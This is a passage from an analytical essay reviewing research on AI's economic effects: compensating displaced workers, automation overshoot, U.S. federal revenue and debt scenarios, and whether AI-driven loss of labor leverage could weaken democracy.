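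His second reason is that governments can compensate workers by taxing wages less and consumption more. At a labor share of 45%, he reckons, workers would pay 45 cents of each extra dollar of consumption tax, so each dollar shifted would save them 55 cents. A shift worth 5% of GDP would give them 2.75% of GDP without raising total taxes. This assumes that workers' share of consumption matches their share of income. Owners probably save more of their income, which would make the relief smaller. There is also less wage tax to cut as the labor share falls. At present rates, payroll taxes would raise only about 2.3% of GDP once the labor share had fallen to 22.9%, so abolishing them would cover less than half of the techno-optimist transfer. Cutting income tax on wages could add to this, but neither tax cut helps people without wages, who Tabarrok agrees would need payments.

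He also points out that governments have found large sums quickly before. American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5% of GDP in 2020, and Britain paid slaveowners roughly 5% of GDP after abolition. Both are well short of 9%, and neither lasted long. The British payment also went to people with great political influence, which displaced office workers might lack.

### Do governments already know what to do?

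Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, argues that market economies pay people for working and for owning things, but children, old people, carers and people between jobs often do little paid work and own little. Welfare states support them with unemployment benefits, child allowances, health care and education, and AI would add to a group that governments know how to help. Americans already move from work to joblessness more than 60 million times a year. Bruenig would also limit concentrated wealth through public ownership and targeted corporate taxes.

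Automation could even make welfare states easier to run. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* notes that voters worry about high taxes and generous benefits because both can discourage work. If work becomes less valuable, this matters less, and higher productivity makes the benefits easier to afford. That may be true once machines do most things, but during the transition the economy would still need nurses and electricians, so discouraging work would still be a problem.

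Bruenig is right that the tools exist, but the 60 million figure is weak evidence that they would be enough. It covers all kinds of moves out of work, including short gaps between jobs, and a few months of benefits do little for someone whose occupation is disappearing. Unemployment benefits also don't help people who keep their jobs at lower pay, and in Jackson and Kanik's model the whole loss comes from lower pay. Voters may not want this remedy either. In a Blue Rose Research poll that Bruenig cites, 54% of Americans wanted the response to AI unemployment to be "creating good-paying jobs" and only 17% wanted direct income support.

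Some history supports Bruenig. American productivity grew by about 3% a year from 1947 to 1973, and most people's living standards rose quickly. Baker (2026), in *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom*, attributes these broad gains to institutions that promoted equality, above all unions, which included about a third of private-sector workers in the 1950s. Baker doubts that AI will bring a boom and thinks sharing its gains would be the easy part. But his explanation implies that fast growth is not enough without such institutions, and American unions are far weaker now. Korinek and Stiglitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, write that economists set themselves "too easy a goal" if they show only that technology can make everybody better off and don't say how.

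### Would inequality rise at all?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favors rapid adoption of technology, doubts that there would be much loss to compensate for. Its *No, AI Will Not Skyrocket Income Inequality* (2026) disputes three theories of why AI would make incomes more unequal.

The first is that a few AI companies will take most of the gains. ITIF replies that if AI raised American GDP from $27 trillion to $100 trillion, three or four companies would have to make more than $75 trillion a year in profit for this to happen. It says they won't, because they compete with each other to sell a tool to other firms. Bruenig agrees, noting that in early 2026 customers could switch between 650 models on a single service, many of them free to run. This is a good argument against AI developers taking most of the gains, but it doesn't address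 the wider worry that the gains will go to owners of capital. In the Growiec model, AI software ends up earning almost nothing and the income goes to whoever owns the chips and robots.

The second theory is that AI will do every job. ITIF lists workers it says robots will not replace, including undertakers, plumbers, nurses and chefs, and adds that cheaper goods leave people with money to spend on other things, which creates work. These jobs are plausible weak links, but whether they will last is in dispute, and ITIF asserts that they will without arguing for it.

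ITIF's strongest argument is against the third theory, that AI will mainly help knowledge workers who are already well paid. It thinks the opposite is more likely. If AI replaced half of all lawyers and consultants, fewer people would earn high salaries and everyone else would pay less for legal and consulting services. Economists disagree about this, as Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025) note in *AI Adoption and Inequality*. Pay could well become more equal. But well-paid professionals tend to own shares, so some could lose salary and gain from higher profits, while a call-center worker with no savings would only lose salary. ITIF also says that extreme incomes, such as those of hedge fund managers, drive inequality and that AI won't change this, which is a reason to expect the gap at the top to remain.

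ITIF's *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026) adds that people should judge a technology by its effect on society, not on a single worker or firm. This standard is close to the Kaldor-Hicks test and has the same gap. ITIF also expects growth to protect tax revenue, a claim the next section examines.

### Could automation destroy its own customers?

All of these arguments assume the growth will happen. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes how automation could instead reduce the profits that might pay for compensation, because the workers firms replace are also customers.

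In their model, several identical firms sell the same product. Each firm decides what fraction of its tasks to give to AI, which costs c per task compared with a wage of w, and each further task is harder to automate than the last. A displaced worker recovers a fraction η (eta) of the lost pay through a new job or benefits. Workers spend a fraction λ (lambda) of their income on the product, and owners, in the basic version, spend nothing on it. Each automated task therefore costs the industry sales worth

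ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

With N firms sharing the market equally, the firm that automates loses only ℓ/N, and its rivals lose the rest.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use an example equivalent to a worker who costs $100 and a machine that costs $30. Automating the task saves the firm $70. The worker recovers $30 of the lost pay and would have spent half of the other $70 on the product, so the industry loses $35 in sales. Firms acting together would count a net gain of $35 and stop automating when the cost of integrating another machine reached that amount. A firm with very many rivals ignores nearly all of the lost sales, counts a gain of $70, and automates twice as much. With only two firms, each automates one and a half times as much as would be best for both. A monopolist bears the whole loss, so it doesn't automate too much.

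Each firm does best by automating this much whatever its rivals do, so foreseeing the result doesn't stop them. The outcome is worst when the machine is barely cheaper than the worker. If the machine costs $80 and is easy to install, each firm saves $20 a task while the industry loses $35, so every firm automates everything and all of them make less profit than if none had. In the model, neither a basic income nor a profits tax changes a firm's decision. Retraining and giving workers shares reduce the excess automation, but only a tax on each automated task, which a later section covers, removes it.

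The model's biggest weakness is its treatment of owners. In an extension, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let owners spend part of their profits on the product. This reduces the excess automation but doesn't end it, because each firm still loses only part of the sales its automation destroys. When machines are barely cheaper than people, owners would have to spend more than the entire saving to replace the lost sales. But the model covers a single industry. In a whole economy, owners also buy other things and invest, for instance in data centers, and that spending becomes other people's income. The model also leaves out the central bank, which can cut interest rates when spending weakens.

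The model also counts the revenue firms lose when prices fall, but not what customers gain from paying less. In the basic version, each firm makes the same quantity however much it automates, so weaker demand lowers the price and no goods go unsold. In an extension with more productive AI, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that measuring everything in money understates the gains in what people can buy.

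The result also depends on displaced workers ending up with lower incomes. If they found better-paid work, the same logic would make firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this is unlikely, because workers who lost their jobs in the past suffered large and lasting drops in pay.

*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) suggests that the effect on spending is small at present. For every dollar of AI rents, meaning income above what it takes to bring the technology into use, workers exposed to AI reduce demand by 2.5 cents, while shareholders and other workers raise it by 2.1 cents. Even if AI rents reached 10% of GDP, the shortfall would be less than 0.04% of GDP. This calculation describes small changes from current conditions, so it doesn't rule out a larger shortfall if AI displaced workers much faster. Hemenway Falk and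 Tsoukalas say that evidence for their theory would be industries in which profits fall while firms lay off many workers, and they accept that displacement has not yet been big or fast enough to produce it.

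## What would happen to government revenue and debt?

Compensating people for lost pay takes public money, and governments raise much of that money by taxing pay. In the ten-person economy, AI raised output by half but cut payroll tax revenue by a fifth. Real governments also tax profits, dividends and spending, so the effect on their total revenue is harder to predict. Technology executives have told Washington that AI will bring in vast new tax revenue, a claim Riedl (2026) rejects in *Even an AI-Sparked Economic Miracle Will Not Save the Federal Budget*. Most researchers who have estimated AI's effect on the American budget expect an improvement, but a much smaller one than the extra growth alone would suggest.

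### Where the money comes from

Personal income tax brings in roughly a quarter of tax revenue across the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries. Social security contributions, which workers and employers pay on wages, bring in another quarter. Value-added tax (VAT), which firms collect on what people buy, raises about a fifth, and corporate income tax about an eighth. In Britain, income tax and national insurance, the country's social security contribution, made up 42% of tax revenue in 2024/25, according to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*.

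A fall in wages directly reduces revenue from income tax and social security contributions. It reduces VAT revenue only if total spending falls, so a high VAT gives a country some protection. Spending may still fall if income shifts from workers to owners of capital, who tend to save more of it. The United States has no VAT, and its federal government relies on taxing wages more than most governments do.

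Estimates of that dependence vary. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), from the research organization RAND, treats individual and payroll taxes as taxes on labor income and finds that they made up 84% of federal revenue in 2024. A later RAND brief, *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026), puts the share that comes from labor at about two-thirds. The two figures are compatible because Americans also pay individual income tax on dividends, interest, capital gains and the profits of many private businesses, which probably accounts for most of the 17-point gap. The lower figure is the better guide to the revenue at risk from AI, since tax on dividends and capital gains would go up if AI raised profits. Brookings' *Future tax policy* puts the share at about three quarters.

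Most OECD countries tax labor income considerably more than capital income (Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*). In the United States, the top federal rate on wages is 37%, compared with 21% for corporate profits and 23.8% for long-term capital gains (Axios, *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem*, 2026). Many people also hold their shares in retirement accounts with further tax advantages. These rates are hard to compare directly because a company's profit can be taxed twice, once in the company and again when the shareholder sells.

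### What an extra $100 is worth to the Treasury

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) uses average tax rates to compare how much federal revenue AI would raise depending on who receives the added income and in what form. American households pay 20.6% of their income in federal personal, payroll, corporate and excise taxes, and households in the top fifth pay 25.9%. If AI adds $100 to national income and everybody gets their usual share, the Treasury collects about $21. If the top fifth gets all of it, in their usual mix of pay and investment income, the Treasury collects about $26. If it is all capital income, Dynan and colleagues estimate that the Treasury collects about $15.

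They reach the $15 in four steps:

1. New investments that earn only enough to cover their cost face little tax. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget forecasts for Congress, puts the rate at about 6% for equipment and 21% for buildings. Dynan and colleagues use 10% as a rough average.
2. Existing assets and unusually high profits face more. A company pays 21%, and its shareholders then pay an effective 9% or so of what is left, because they can put off selling and their heirs escape tax on past gains. Together that makes 1 − (0.79 × 0.91), or 28%.
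3. Half of AI's capital income is of each kind, which gives an average of 19%.
4. Some owners evade tax, which brings the rate down to 15%.

The even split in step 3 is a guess, and the result depends on it. The same method would give about $18.60 if three quarters of the income came from existing assets and unusually high profits, and about $11.50 if only a quarter did. One argument for the lower figure is that, in the Growiec model, the income under full automation ends up with the owners of chips and robots, and CBO expects equipment to face the lowest tax rate of any kind of capital. Brookings describes an extreme case, which it calls hypothetical, in which AI systems run AI companies by themselves, reinvest nearly everything and so report little taxable profit.

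### Four scenarios for the federal debt

Under current law, CBO expects publicly held federal debt to climb from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056. That baseline already includes a small boost from AI of 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the next decade. Dynan and colleagues add larger AI effects to the baseline, but they don't say how likely each scenario is.

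| Scenario | Extra TFP growth a year | Fewer workers | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years, compared with baseline | Debt in 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion | 39% of GDP lower | 136% |
| Gains to the top fifth | 0.5 points | None | Top fifth, as pay and capital income | 49% lower | 126% |
| Job losses | 0.5 points | 2% | Top fifth, as pay and capital income | 49% lower | 126% |
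| Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the top fifth | 49% lower | 126% |

In the first three scenarios, GDP is 16% above the baseline after thirty years, but debt is still well above today's level. If Congress does nothing to reduce inequality, the federal budget does better when the gains go to the top fifth than when everybody shares them, because richer households pay higher tax rates.

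The debt figure is the same in the job-loss scenario because Dynan and colleagues assume that GDP doesn't change. About 3 million people are out of work at any given time, but those who still have jobs make up for the lost output by working longer or more productively. Dynan and colleagues also leave out any extra benefits that people without work would claim, and they say that debt would fall by less if GDP were lower.

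The capital-wins scenario has twice the growth of the scenario in which the top fifth gains, but its debt ends up no further below the baseline. By year thirty GDP is 35% higher, and all of the extra income goes to owners. An extra 35 units of income would raise about 9 units of tax at 25.9%, the rate on the top fifth's usual mix of pay and capital income, but about 5 at the 15% rate on capital. The difference is nearly 3% of that year's GDP, and smaller gaps add to the debt in earlier decades. If the top fifth had received the same income in its usual mix, debt would have been 94 points of GDP below the baseline, at about 81% of GDP, which is less than it is now. The lower tax rate on capital therefore adds 45 points of GDP to the debt.

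### Why part of the gain may not happen

In the shared-gains scenario, growth improves the debt ratio mainly because noninterest spending grows more slowly than GDP, which accounts for 30 of the 39 points. Higher revenue contributes only 2 points because revenue grows at almost the same rate as the economy. The remaining 7 come from today's debt shrinking relative to a larger economy, even after allowing for higher interest rates.

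Spending lags for several reasons. Social Security, the federal pension program, bases a new retiree's benefit on wages but afterwards raises it only with prices, so benefits fall behind when wages grow fast. CBO holds spending on Medicare, the health program for older people, unchanged for the first ten years of faster growth. Fewer people are poor enough to qualify for Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes. Discretionary spending, which Congress sets every year for things like defense, roads and research, falls from 6.1% of GDP in 2025 to 4.5% in 2056.

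Dynan and colleagues doubt that politicians would let all of this improvement happen, and call it "at least partly illusory". Nondefense discretionary spending has shown no trend relative to GDP for six decades, and defense spending has shown none for three. Benefits outside Social Security and the big health programs have also kept pace with the economy for sixty years. As voters get richer, they tend to want better roads and schools, and the government has to match rising private pay to keep its staff.

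If Congress kept all noninterest spending at the share of GDP it would otherwise have had, only about 9 of the 39 points of debt reduction would remain, and debt in 2056 would be around 166% of GDP instead of 136%. That assumption is harsh because the price indexing of pensions is already law, and Congress would have to pass new legislation to undo it, whereas it votes on discretionary spending every year. Debt would likely end up between the two figures.

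Interest rates add more uncertainty. CBO expects them to rise by about as much as TFP growth does. If they didn't rise at all, debt in the shared-gains scenario would be another 12% of GDP lower. Money from abroad could hold rates down, but they could rise if heavy borrowing to build data centers and power plants continues.

### The cost of displaced workers

In May 2026, the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, published a model that accounts for some workers leaving the labor force. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) describes the model, in which productivity grows by 2.5% a year for five years, compared with 1.8% over the past decade. With full employment, debt in 2035 is 100.3% of GDP, about the same as today, instead of the 118% expected without the surge. If some workers leave the labor force permanently and receive about $5,500 a year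 each, roughly what the government now spends on an unemployed worker, debt reaches 108%. If they receive about $42,000 each, as much as the average retiree, it reaches 112%.

In the best case, debt stabilizes because nearly everyone still has a job. *AI could solve America's $39 trillion debt crisis* (Angelo, 2026) misreads this case as showing that AI can fully stop the rise in debt only if the government gives no support to the workers AI displaces. Even with the generous payments, debt is 6 points lower than it would be without AI. The lost work also appears to damage the budget more than the support does. Going from full employment to a smaller workforce, with $5,500 for each displaced worker, adds nearly 8 points to debt, and paying those workers almost eight times as much adds only 4 more.

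A separate Yale study by John Iselin and Ryan Nunn, published in July, covers only revenue. They project that federal revenue in 2030 would be up to $216 billion higher if GDP grew by 3.3% a year and labor's share of income fell, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). The projected deficit that year is $2.2 trillion. The revenue gain would be about twice as large if labor's share stayed the same. In a slow-growth scenario, revenue hardly changes.

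Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, consider a wider set of costs. A once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the annual deficit from about 6% of GDP to about 2% by 2036. They then list five things that could take back more than half of that improvement:

- People live longer and draw pensions and medical benefits for more years.
- Displaced workers claim income support.
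- Income moves to capital, which the government taxes less.
- Interest rates rise.
- An AI arms race raises defense spending.

Losing half the improvement would leave a deficit of about 4% of GDP, much smaller than today's but still large enough to worry about. If AI helps cure diseases, Social Security pays benefits for longer, but few people would count that cost against the technology. Harris and colleagues find that GDP growth affects projected deficits far more than anything else in their model.

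### What if AI only replaces workers?

RAND's results are gloomier, partly because Price and Suresh don't assume that the economy makes up for lost jobs. In their account, households that lose their wages spend less, which hurts businesses and reduces tax receipts a second time. Their four scenarios vary by whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI companies charge monopoly prices or only what the AI costs to run. They apply each scenario to an economy in which AI displaces 10% of the workforce and to a hypothetical one in which it displaces everybody.

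An invented example shows the effect of pricing. A customer pays a firm $100 to prepare a tax return, and $80 of that goes to the accountant. If one company controls the AI that can do the job, it can charge the firm just under $80. The customer still pays about $100, and most of the accountant's pay becomes the AI company's profit. The government can still tax the money, but at the corporate rate. Price and Suresh find that corporate rates would have to roughly double, from 21% to about 42%, to match the rates on labor. Dynan and colleagues' figures give a similar gap, since the $15 would have to rise by nearly three quarters to reach $26.

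If many companies offer the AI at cost, say $5, competition pushes the price of a tax return down toward $5. The customer saves about $95, but the accountant has lost the work and nobody makes much profit, so there is almost nothing left to tax. If this happened across the whole economy, prices would fall, and GDP in dollars could fall too, even if the country produced as much as before. Government debt would not shrink with it, so a 10% fall in dollar GDP would by itself push American debt from 101% to 112% of GDP.

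Cheap AI doesn't have to lead to this outcome, because the customer can spend the $95 on something else, and it then becomes someone else's taxable income. GDP in dollars falls only if total spending falls, and central banks can usually help prevent that. Price and Suresh recommend using monetary or fiscal policy to keep spending up, so their deflation scenario requires a policy failure as well as cheap AI.

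Even in milder cases, where displaced workers find jobs with similar pay, Price and Suresh say the damage to the budget would be like that of a recession. Wenger expects AI to displace 10 to 15% of the hours Americans work over the next fifteen years, with lawyers, software developers, analysts and financial professionals hit hardest. Because the income tax is progressive, losing one $200,000 salary costs the Treasury more than losing four $50,000 salaries. If ITIF is right that AI will narrow the gap between professionals and everyone else, AI would reduce both income inequality among workers and federal revenue.

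### How far would the labor share have to fall?

*AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, from the think tank ITIF, argues that the tax base is in little danger. Its model starts with a labor share of 57% and $4.7 trillion in tax revenue, which a year of ordinary growth raises to $4.9 trillion. For revenue to stay at $4.7 trillion, labor's share would have to fall to about 52% in the first year, 47% in the second and 21% in the tenth. The share has fallen by an average of 0.1 percentage points a year over the past 73 years, and ITIF says the decline in its model "borders on implausible".

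In the model, taxes take about 17% of labor income and also about 17% of GDP, so the two rates cancel out. The labor share at which revenue drops below its starting level after t years is then roughly

1 / (1 + g)^t − 0.43

where g is the annual growth of GDP and 0.43 is the part of income that didn't go to labor at the start. ITIF's figures fit a growth rate of about 4.5%, which includes inflation. Its threshold therefore protects the number of dollars the government collects, not what they can buy. With growth of 2% after inflation, the threshold in year ten is a labor share of 39%, not 21%.

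Even 39% is too low a threshold for alarm, because the cost of pensions, health care and public wages grows along with the economy. At ITIF's own threshold of 21%, revenue in the model is about 11% of GDP instead of 17%, and the United States already runs large deficits at 17%. The budget can therefore get much worse even if revenue meets ITIF's test every year.

ITIF's model also overstates the revenue loss, because it subtracts the tax that workers no longer pay but adds nothing for the tax on the capital income that replaces their wages. If owners pay 15% on that income, as Dynan and colleagues estimate, most of the loss in the model disappears.

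### Why the estimates disagree

Suppose 10% of GDP moves from wages to capital income and GDP stays the same. The table below shows the revenue loss at the tax rates in these studies. The last column shows how much GDP would have to grow for revenue to return to its original dollar amount, assuming revenue starts at 17% of GDP.

| Whose wages disappear, and what replaces them | Tax rate on wages | Tax rate on capital income | Revenue lost | Extra GDP needed |
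|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average wages, with no tax on the new capital income | 17% | 0% | 1.7% of GDP | 11% |
| Average wages, with tax on the new capital income | 17% | 15% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Income typical of the top fifth | 25.9% | 15% | 1.1% | 7% |
| Highly paid work, replaced by corporate profit | 42% | 21% | 2.1% | 14% |

The top row uses ITIF's method and the third uses the rates from Dynan and colleagues. The bottom row uses the rates implied by Price and Suresh's finding that corporate tax would have to double, and leaves out the tax that shareholders pay. The same shift in income can cost the government almost nothing or more than 2% of GDP a year, depending mostly on whose work AI takes over. The tax on profits could nearly make up for the lost revenue if AI mainly replaces call-center staff, but not if it mainly replaces lawyers and software developers.

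The growth that Dynan and colleagues assume in their first three scenarios would add about 5% to GDP after ten years and 16% after thirty. The 5% gain would cover only the second row, while the 16% gain would cover every row. So a government can come out ahead in the long run and still be short of money for a decade or two, much like the workers in the previous section. The studies disagree partly because they look at different dates. Dynan and colleagues report mainly where debt stands after thirty years, the Yale revenue study stops at 2030, and Harris and colleagues look ten years ahead.

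The studies also differ on spending. ITIF leaves it out. Dynan and colleagues have it grow more slowly than GDP under current rules, but warn that this may not last. Harris and colleagues add costs caused specifically by AI.

None of the published budget estimates combines very fast growth with very fast displacement, and that combination may be the hardest to pay for. In the capital-wins scenario, GDP is 35% higher after thirty years, but workers' total income is no higher than it would have been without AI. In the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, GDP is already 32% above its no-AI path by 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

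Faster growth would raise tax revenue sooner. If owners received all the extra income and paid 15% on it, the Treasury would collect more in 2030 than it would have without AI, by about 3.6% of GDP. That is less than half of the 9% of GDP needed to restore the total pay of cognitive occupations.

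## Could economic success weaken democracy?

A government that can afford to compensate people still has to choose to do it. In a democracy voters can force that choice, so the case for policy assumes that democracy will survive the change. Several researchers doubt that it will. They think governments have treated ordinary people well largely because they needed them, and that AI could remove the need. Their argument has four steps:

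1. Governments have depended on citizens to produce goods, pay taxes and fight wars.
2. This dependence gave citizens leverage, because they could strike, evade taxes, desert or revolt. Rulers granted schools, welfare and votes partly to keep their cooperation.
3. AI that replaces workers, soldiers and officials removes the leverage.
4. Governments, or the owners of AI, can then ignore what citizens want, even if elections continue.

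### Why did governments share power?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. The title refers to a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any sudden takeover by machines. Citizens influence a state by voting, but also because the state can't function without them. As co-author David Duvenaud said on the 80,000 Hours podcast, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." A government that wants a productive economy has a reason to build schools, and one that recruits its soldiers from the general population can't mistreat that population too badly. The paper cites South Korea and Taiwan as autocracies whose investment in education helped turn them into democracies about two generations later.

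Industrialization may also have made democracy less frightening to the rich. According to Tech Policy Press' *When We Are No Longer Needed*, the poor had previously demanded land reform, which elites could not accept. Factory owners needed educated workers, so they had more interests in common with the poor. Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, suggests that automation could reverse this. Dictatorship was the usual form of government before industrialization and might become so again if labor lost its value.

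The history suggests that being needed helps people win rights but doesn't guarantee them. The Soviet Union depended on its workers and soldiers as much as any country did, yet for most of its existence it gave them no free elections. The argument about AI requires a different claim, that people who already have rights will lose them once nobody needs their work.

### What would AI change?

Kulveit and colleagues look at three things citizens provide: tax revenue, security and the running of the law. If AI companies produced most of the country's income, the government would get most of its money from them, and educating citizens would no longer add much to tax revenue. This is a long way off, since the American federal government still gets most of its money from taxes on people's work.

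The danger from automating security could come sooner, because a government doesn't need to automate the whole economy to automate its police. Police officers and soldiers can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow the government, but machines would do neither unless somebody designed them to. AI surveillance could also identify the organizers of a protest before it starts. There is some evidence that surveillance helps governments suppress unrest. Beraja and colleagues, cited in Carvalho's *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), found that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases reduce it. They also found that China exports the technology to many countries, especially autocracies and weak democracies.

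The law depends on officials and judges, who interpret it and can soften or resist a bad order. If AI systems drafted laws and decided cases, fewer people would be in a position to object.

Compensating workers could solve their money problem but weaken democracy further. A government that relies on its citizens' taxes needs their cooperation, but one whose citizens rely on its payments could threaten to cut them off. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that using the state to fix the economy makes people depend more on the state being responsive to them, just as other pressures make it less responsive. The risk depends on how the payments are designed. A payment that officials can withdraw at will gives them more power than one that a constitution protects, and public ownership of AI companies might give citizens an even stronger claim.

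*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, describes a milder future in which people are richer than today and still vote, but politicians rely on AI advice that few people can check. In the worst future it describes, people can't afford land or energy because AI systems outbid them. The paper supports these scenarios with reasoning and historical analogy and presents no new data.

### Would companies hold the power?

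Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, worries more about the owners of AI than about the state. In Carvalho's scenario, governments exempt AI companies from ordinary regulation and give them financial backing to stay ahead of rivals. The companies can then raise money cheaply and buy up energy suppliers, chip makers and the firms that sell AI products.

AI companies also gain power over their customers. Suppose a firm replaces staff who cost $1 million a year with AI that costs $300,000. Once the staff have gone and the firm has rebuilt its work around the AI, it has little choice but to pay if the supplier raises the price to nearly $1 million. Economists call this the hold-up problem. In an extreme case, an AI company could cut off a whole country, which would be like a national strike. A government that relied on AI companies for revenue would also have to bargain with them over taxes and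 spending.

All of this requires that few companies sell AI. Carvalho accepts that cheap AI, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, would weaken the AI companies' market power. The profits might then go to companies that build products with AI, just as Google and Amazon profited more from the internet than its equipment suppliers did.

Carvalho thinks a deeper problem would remain even if AI were cheap, because the rich would no longer need anybody else, whereas even feudal lords needed stewards and blacksmiths. A family that owns a car factory currently sells cars, pays wages and taxes, and hires cooks and gardeners. With advanced robots, it could convert the factory to make robots that grow its food and clean its house. The factory would then generate no sales or wages to tax, and the family would have no interest in public schools or hospitals.

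The self-sufficient family is the least convincing part of Carvalho's scenario. Carvalho reports that one Taiwanese company makes 92% of the world's advanced processors, using equipment that only one Dutch company makes. Families that depend on supply chains like these can't retreat from the economy, though they might need far fewer people in it. Carvalho presents the whole scenario as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome.

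The more ordinary claim that wealth buys political influence has better evidence. Carvalho cites research finding that wealthy Americans already have far more influence over policy than the middle class or the poor. The United States has also been through extreme economic concentration before. According to Kurz's *How Capitalism Became a Threat to Democracy* (2024), more than 2,000 firms merged into 157 conglomerates between 1895 and 1904. American democracy survived, with the help of antitrust cases and a federal income tax, but conglomerates at that time still needed millions of workers.

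### Are oil states a good comparison?

Some countries, called *rentier states*, live mainly on rents from a resource such as oil instead of on taxes, so they don't need most of their citizens to work for that income. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that AI would put rich countries in the same position. Oil states have less reason to build good schools because their oil revenue doesn't depend on them. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect, because it doesn't run out and could also replace the soldiers and officials that an oil state still needs.

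Oil states have turned out very differently. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries received resource rents of a little over $8,000 a person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers who feared revolt built welfare states. Omanis got schools and clinics even though their ruler didn't need their taxes, but they had to be able to threaten him in some other way. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would work against a government with AI surveillance and armed drones.

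A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, also cited in *The Intelligence Curse*, found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905 by the time it found oil. Its state investment fund now holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each citizen.

This is good news for the United States and Europe, but Norway is an easier case than it looks because it still depends on people who work and pay taxes. Oil supplies about 30% of its government's revenue, compared with about 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest watching for when corporate taxes, which made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, reach the share that oil supplies in oil-rich countries. Norway's success at 30% suggests that this would be a poor warning sign on its own. I know of no democracy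 that has stopped needing its citizens' work, so I have no direct evidence of whether one would stay democratic.

AI also differs from oil in who owns it. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) explains that oil is unusually easy to tax and that the state often owns the industry because drilling needs large upfront investment. Private companies own most leading AI systems, and they can move their profits and new investment abroad. The oil comparison therefore predicts a government that is too independent of everyone, while Carvalho predicts one too dependent on a few companies. The United States looks closer to Carvalho's prediction, at least for now.

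### Can people keep power without being needed?

Trammell and Patel dispute the claim that political power follows economic power, though people often cite them for it. They trace the claim to Garfinkel, and to Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that democracy spread when industry gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could organize. Trammell and Patel reply that it should be possible to keep democratic control even after labor has become comparatively useless.

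They give two reasons to expect redistribution to get easier while democracy lasts. A government would no longer need to encourage hard work by letting people keep most of what they earn. Voters also see inequality from inherited wealth as less fair than inequality from wages, so they would be more willing to tax that wealth. But they acknowledge that taxing capital is hard when its owners can invest elsewhere.

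They also note that power can come from being able to cause destruction, not only from being necessary for production. AI might spread this destructive ability widely, for example by making it easier to engineer a virus. They don't want people to hold the world to ransom, but they argue that a society could deliberately give people enough power to demand a say. They compare this to physical fitness, which used to come from work and now comes from going to the gym.

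Kulveit answered that an engineered virus threatens people much more than it threatens a state that runs on machines. If the threat worked, governments would have a reason to keep their populations small or tightly controlled. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, agrees, and doubts that voters would remain the main source of power once they supplied neither economic nor military strength. I think Kulveit has the better argument, because bioweapons are a terrible foundation for democracy and Trammell and Patel don't say what the political equivalent of the gym would be.

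But people can have political power without posing a threat. Pensioners rarely strike or serve in armies, yet they do well in many democracies. In almost every year since 2011, Britain has raised its state pension by inflation, average earnings growth or 2.5%, whichever was highest. Pensioners get results like this by voting in large numbers. Still, they are a minority, and most of the working majority that pays for them expects to retire one day. If nearly everyone in a country lived like a pensioner, they would have no such majority to rely on.

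Votes and laws remain formally valid whether or not employers need people's labor. But someone has to stop a president who ignores an election result, usually judges, officials and officers who refuse to go along. So it probably matters most whether people still hold those jobs, and a country could keep people in them long after automating its offices and factories.

### Does rapid change itself endanger democracy?

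AI could damage democracy much earlier and in a more familiar way if people who lose income turn against the political system, which could happen without anybody becoming useless. The best evidence comes from the rise in Chinese imports after 2000, which did lasting economic harm to American towns that depended on manufacturing.

*How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) reports that right-wing Republicans began to win more often in the places most exposed to competition from Chinese imports, many of them replacing moderate Democrats. The underlying study, *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020), covers elections from 2000 to 2016. It compares places by how far their industries competed with Chinese goods, using only the part of import growth that came from China's rise and not from local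 conditions. Similar political shifts happened in Europe.

Congressional politics became more polarized. Exposed counties with a white majority became more likely to elect a conservative Republican, while those where minorities made up most of the population became more likely to elect a liberal Democrat. Moderate Democrats lost out in both. In presidential elections, exposed counties moved toward the Republican candidate. The shift began before the 2016 election, so that campaign can't be the only cause. Autor and colleagues call the evidence "strong though not definitive".

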